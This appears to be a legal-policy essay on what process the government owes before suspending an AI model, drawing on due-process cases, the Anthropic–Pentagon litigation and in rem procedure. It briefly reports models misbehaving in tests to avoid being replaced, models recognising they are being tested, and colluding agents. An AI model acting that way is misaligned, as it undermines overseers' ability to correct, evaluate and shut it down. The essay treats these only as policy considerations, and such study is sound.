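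Users have weaker rights, even when they lose a great deal. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* mentions British lawmakers' concern that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline. A 1980 Supreme Court case suggests that American users in that position would have no constitutional right to a hearing. Officials had decided that a nursing home no longer qualified for public funding, which meant many of its elderly residents would have to move. The Court ruled that only the home had a right to contest the decision, because the harm to the residents was indirect.

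This leaves the developer as the only party sure of a hearing, and its interests can differ from its users'. A company negotiating with the government over several products might give up one model to protect the others. Nobody would then challenge the evidence against the model, even if it was safe and a hospital depended on it. Congress could let users and independent researchers submit evidence at the hearing without letting each of them delay a decision.

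### Balancing the interests in a suspension

How much of a hearing the developer should get, and when, depends mainly on a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. A state agency reviewed his medical reports, concluded that he was no longer disabled and let him respond in writing. The government then stopped the payments, and Eldridge argued that it should have given him a hearing first.

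The Court ruled against Eldridge after weighing three things: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much more procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of that procedure. Eldridge could have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won, and the dispute was mostly about written medical evidence, which he could answer in writing.

For a suspended model, the private interest is the developer's loss of revenue and customers. A large company can survive two weeks offline more easily than most people can go without their income. But the company probably won't receive anything like back pay if the order was a mistake, and a one-product start-up might not survive the suspension. The loss grows with time, so an order that requires little procedure in its first week may require much more by its tenth.

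Under the second factor, the mistake that a hearing can prevent is an order issued without enough evidence to meet the legal standard. If the law requires only a small but real chance of serious harm, an order can be lawful even though the model turns out to be safe. Officials are quite likely to find that chance where the evidence doesn't show it when they read a new technical report in a hurry. The developer can often point out the error within hours and, as in Eldridge's case, could do much of this in writing.

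The developer can respond only if it knows what the evidence is. Maldonado reports that in June the government presented its evidence verbally, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, criticized the government for acting without published criteria or notice. Outside confirmation also lowers the risk of a mistake, which is why the Supreme Court let agencies suspend Mallen and Homar before hearing from them.

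On the third factor, the government has a very strong interest in stopping a serious attack, but giving notice doesn't always undermine that interest. Officials can seize a drug dealer's bank account without warning because the dealer might empty it, but a company that learns its model is about to go offline can't do much to make the model more dangerous. The main drawback of notice is the delay. Even an afternoon could matter if criminals are already using a bypass, though the government can probably wait a day if only one research team knows about it.

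On balance, the early hearing suggested above seems better, along with a written explanation no later than the order and, if the danger allows, a few hours to reply first. Maldonado would go further and normally give the company a set period to fix the flaw before the government restricts anything, unless there is a credible risk of catastrophe. That suits a narrow flaw that few people know about but would be too slow for one that is already circulating.

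Anthropic has asked for less protection than one might expect. Rozenshtein notes that days before the June order, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a frontier model if an outside assessment shows unacceptable risks, with safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

### Two courts and the "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest thing to a judicial test of these questions. In late February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March, Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes. Challenges under one statute go to federal trial courts and challenges under the other go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic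 sued in both places. So far it has won one case and lost the other.

On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it due process. Judge Rita Lin applied the *Mathews* test and identified the interest at stake as Anthropic's good name combined with its right to compete for federal work. Damage to reputation alone does not usually require a hearing, but it does when the government also takes away a legal right. Lin relied partly on a 1971 case about a law that let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and forbid anyone to sell them liquor. She did not decide whether the restrictions, which Anthropic estimated would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, also took its property.

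Her treatment of the second factor is the most useful part for AI regulation. The government's whole explanation was a four-page memo. Its main fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted undisputed evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a version once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government stopped defending its claim in court. A letter to Anthropic before the decision could have cleared up the misunderstanding.

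The government also argued that future versions might contain hidden weaknesses. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and controls when to deploy it, so there was time to hear from the company first. She accepted that a real emergency can justify acting before a hearing. Otherwise, the government must notify the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company respond, at least in writing.

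In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another vendor, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to refuse to hear from the company before banning it.

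The other court, the D.C. Circuit, was much more deferential. In April it refused to pause the supply chain risk label while it considered the case. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it upheld the label by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority rejected both the free speech and due process claims. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic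 a supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 20, while the request was pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in effect in late September.

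Neither decision settles what process a company should get before the government suspends a model for the public. Both concern what the military and its suppliers may buy, and a government normally has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. A company could therefore argue that an order affecting all its customers requires more process. The government could reply that a dangerous model in public use justifies emergency action more than a contract dispute does. The AI Kill Switch Act would send companies' challenges to the D.C. Circuit. If the September decision stands, that court would probably defer heavily when an official cites national security.

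Claude was not a party to either case. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists supporting briefs from Catholic theologians, retired officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google, but describes Claude as a product.

### Naming the property as the defendant

American law already has a procedure for deciding what to do with a dangerous thing. In an in rem ("against the thing") case, the property itself is the named defendant, and anyone with an interest in it can contest the case. In 1909, for example, federal officials seized a shipment of Coca-Cola syrup, claiming that its caffeine was harmful. The company contested the case, *United States v. Forty Barrels and Twenty Kegs of Coca-Cola*, which reached the Supreme Court. After the Court sent it back for trial in 1916, Coca-Cola settled and reduced the caffeine.

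Food and drug officials still use this procedure. The government files a complaint against the goods, and marshals seize them. The owner can then file a claim and demand a jury trial. If the government wins, the court can order the goods destroyed or release them under a bond so the owner can fix them under official supervision.

An in rem action, which is brought against the property itself, fits an AI model better than impeachment does. The court can find a product dangerous or unlawful without deciding whether it deserves blame. The owner has a clear right to appear and may be allowed to repair the goods, much as a developer might fix a model and return it to service. An in rem judgment can also bind everyone who claims an interest in the property, while an order against the developer may not cover a cloud company or business partner that holds its own copy.

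A court hearing a case against property normally needs control over that property, which is difficult when it is a model file stored on servers in several states and perhaps abroad. Congress solved a similar problem for domain names in 1999 by letting trademark owners sue the name itself where its registry or registrar is located. Congress could likewise direct cases about a model to the developer's home district.

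Police have used civil forfeiture, the best-known kind of in rem case, to take cash and cars from people they never charged with a crime. Owners often give up because a lawyer would cost more than the property is worth. Much of the abuse comes from letting police departments keep what they take. An AI law should leave ownership with the developer and restrict only how the model is used.

The Supreme Court's forfeiture cases fit the earlier balancing test. In 1974 it upheld Puerto Rico's seizure of a yacht without a prior hearing, partly because the owner could have sailed it away. In 1993 it held that the government should have given notice and a hearing before seizing a house in Hawaii, because a house can't be moved. Hosted weights are more like the house, because a known developer is unlikely to hide them. But an AI system left in use could keep harming people while its developer prepares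 a defense, and that danger could still justify a short suspension before the hearing.

For a hosted model with a known developer, an ordinary order against the company would usually be simpler than an in rem case and work as well. In rem cases would be most useful when nobody can identify the owner, such as when an abandoned agent or stolen weights are running on rented servers. The government could then ask a court to stop the system, publish a notice, and let anyone with a legitimate claim come forward.

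### Other ways the comparison fails

Removing a president reverses an election, which is one of the best arguments for making removal difficult. No one elected Claude, and its users can usually switch to something else, which is a reason to set a lower bar for stopping a model. There are still other reasons for caution. Federal judges are not elected either, but removing one takes the same two-thirds Senate vote, a protection meant to let them rule against powerful people. AI companies also need some protection from officials who dislike them, but a prompt hearing before an independent judge provides it without leaving dangerous models in service.

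Because no one can safely infer an AI system's intent, there is reason to change what the government has to prove, but not necessarily the standard of proof. The supply chain decision shows how this can go wrong. The statute covers anyone who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Anthropic read this as requiring hostile intent, while the majority looked at "what Anthropic does, not why". CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.

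Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk for openly enforcing restrictions in its contract. Her objection has force because a requirement of bad intent keeps ordinary conduct out of a broad statute. A law that drops this requirement needs another limit, which for an AI model could be a specific finding of serious danger.

Unlike a judge, a suspended model may have been running in a million places, but the number of copies alone doesn't justify a lower threshold for suspension. In the earlier formula, the threshold depends on the ratio of the potential harm to the loss from a mistaken suspension. If ten times as many copies mean ten times the harm and ten times the loss, the threshold stays at about 4 percent. It falls only if the harm grows faster than the loss, which could happen if copies work together, as OpenAI's agents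 did against Hugging Face. If the harm grew a hundredfold and the loss only tenfold, the threshold would fall to about 0.4 percent.

One case should cover all copies of an accused system, because separate trials would waste time and might end in different verdicts on the same weights. The developer should still be able to show that some copies are safe, for example because they have no internet access.

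A model can produce a confession or a denial, but neither is testimony. A human witness swears an oath, risks prosecution for lying and usually remembers the event. A model's account of itself can change with the wording of the question, and the model may lack accurate information about how it works. In 2025 Anthropic researchers asked an older Claude model how it had added 36 and 59. Its answer described the standard method of carrying the one, but when the researchers examined its internal activity, they found that it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

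A model's answers are even less reliable as evidence when the model can recognize that it is being tested. Investigators should still question it, because its answers may lead them to logs or behavior that they can check. At a hearing, the transcript should count as a test result for experts to explain, and the side that offers it should disclose the full prompt and how many times it asked the question. These rules change the procedure but not the standard for suspending or withdrawing a system. They also protect the developer, since a model that "admits" to a secret plan may only be following the questioner's suggestion.

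In May, Judge Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit raised a related difficulty when she called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She is right, but the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. If opacity alone justified suspension, a regulator could suspend any frontier model it chose.

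Removing a corrupt judge may discourage others from taking bribes, but suspending a model does not deter other models unless a developer uses the episode in training. Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving advanced AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, partly so that they would have something to lose from a conflict with humans. Without such rights, a penalty can deter only through its effect on the developer. This is a reason to keep punishment separate from suspension, by fining a careless company and suspending a model only for as long as it is dangerous. It is not a reason to lower the standard for stopping models or to create a special procedure for it.

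### If some models have interests that matter

Some writers think it is a mistake to treat every AI system as mere property. In 2024, the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and several colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own, and that companies should start preparing. The Regulatory Review notes that Anthropic calls its model's moral status "deeply uncertain", and criticizes the state laws for closing the question permanently. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that lawmakers would be especially unwise to declare by statute that AI cannot be conscious, because they cannot resolve that scientific and philosophical question. It considers legal personhood a harder question, with costs and benefits, and says lawmakers should avoid lasting decisions on it for now.

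*Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI, have also adopted laws treating embryos as people. If those laws rest on an embryo's potential to become a person, the same reasoning might apply to AI. The comparison is weaker for any particular model because, unlike an embryo, a finished model doesn't develop unless someone retrains it. Any potential to become a person therefore belongs mostly to later models.

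Anthropic has taken limited steps in response to its uncertainty about whether its models have welfare. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about future models, but did not commit to following them. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement but asked for a standard process and more support for users who were attached to it. Anthropic's reasons for the policy included the models' possible welfare, the value of old models to users and researchers, and some tests in which models had misbehaved to avoid being replaced.

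Such an interview has the same weaknesses as other self-reports, so it is poor evidence of what a model wants. But it takes little effort, and it creates a record that people may understand better later.

Even if a frontier model has interests, they do not clearly justify an impeachment-style bar for suspending it. We would not want to remove a person from the world on weak evidence, but a suspension does not destroy the weights, and a model that isn't running presumably does not suffer. If the harm lies in ending a running copy, providers already do that whenever a conversation or task finishes. Short restrictions on human beings, whose interests nobody doubts, do not require such a high bar either. Health officials can quarantine someone who may have caught a dangerous disease without proving that the person is ill.

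Moderate concern for the model's own interests would also change the earlier example very little. If those interests made a wrongful suspension twice as bad, the threshold would rise from about 4 percent to about 7 percent. Someone who believes that millions of copies each have strong interests could reach a much higher threshold, but would first have to explain why a pause harms the copies.

Unlike suspension, deletion cannot be reversed. If there is even a modest chance that a model's interests matter, keeping an encrypted copy is a small burden compared with the possible wrong, and investigators and courts may need the weights anyway. A law could require an independent review before anyone deletes a frontier model, with someone appointed to argue for keeping it. The developer may be the wrong party to make that argument, since it might prefer to destroy evidence of its own negligence.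 These protections don't require treating the model as a person, just as laws against cruelty have protected animals for two centuries without giving them standing to sue.
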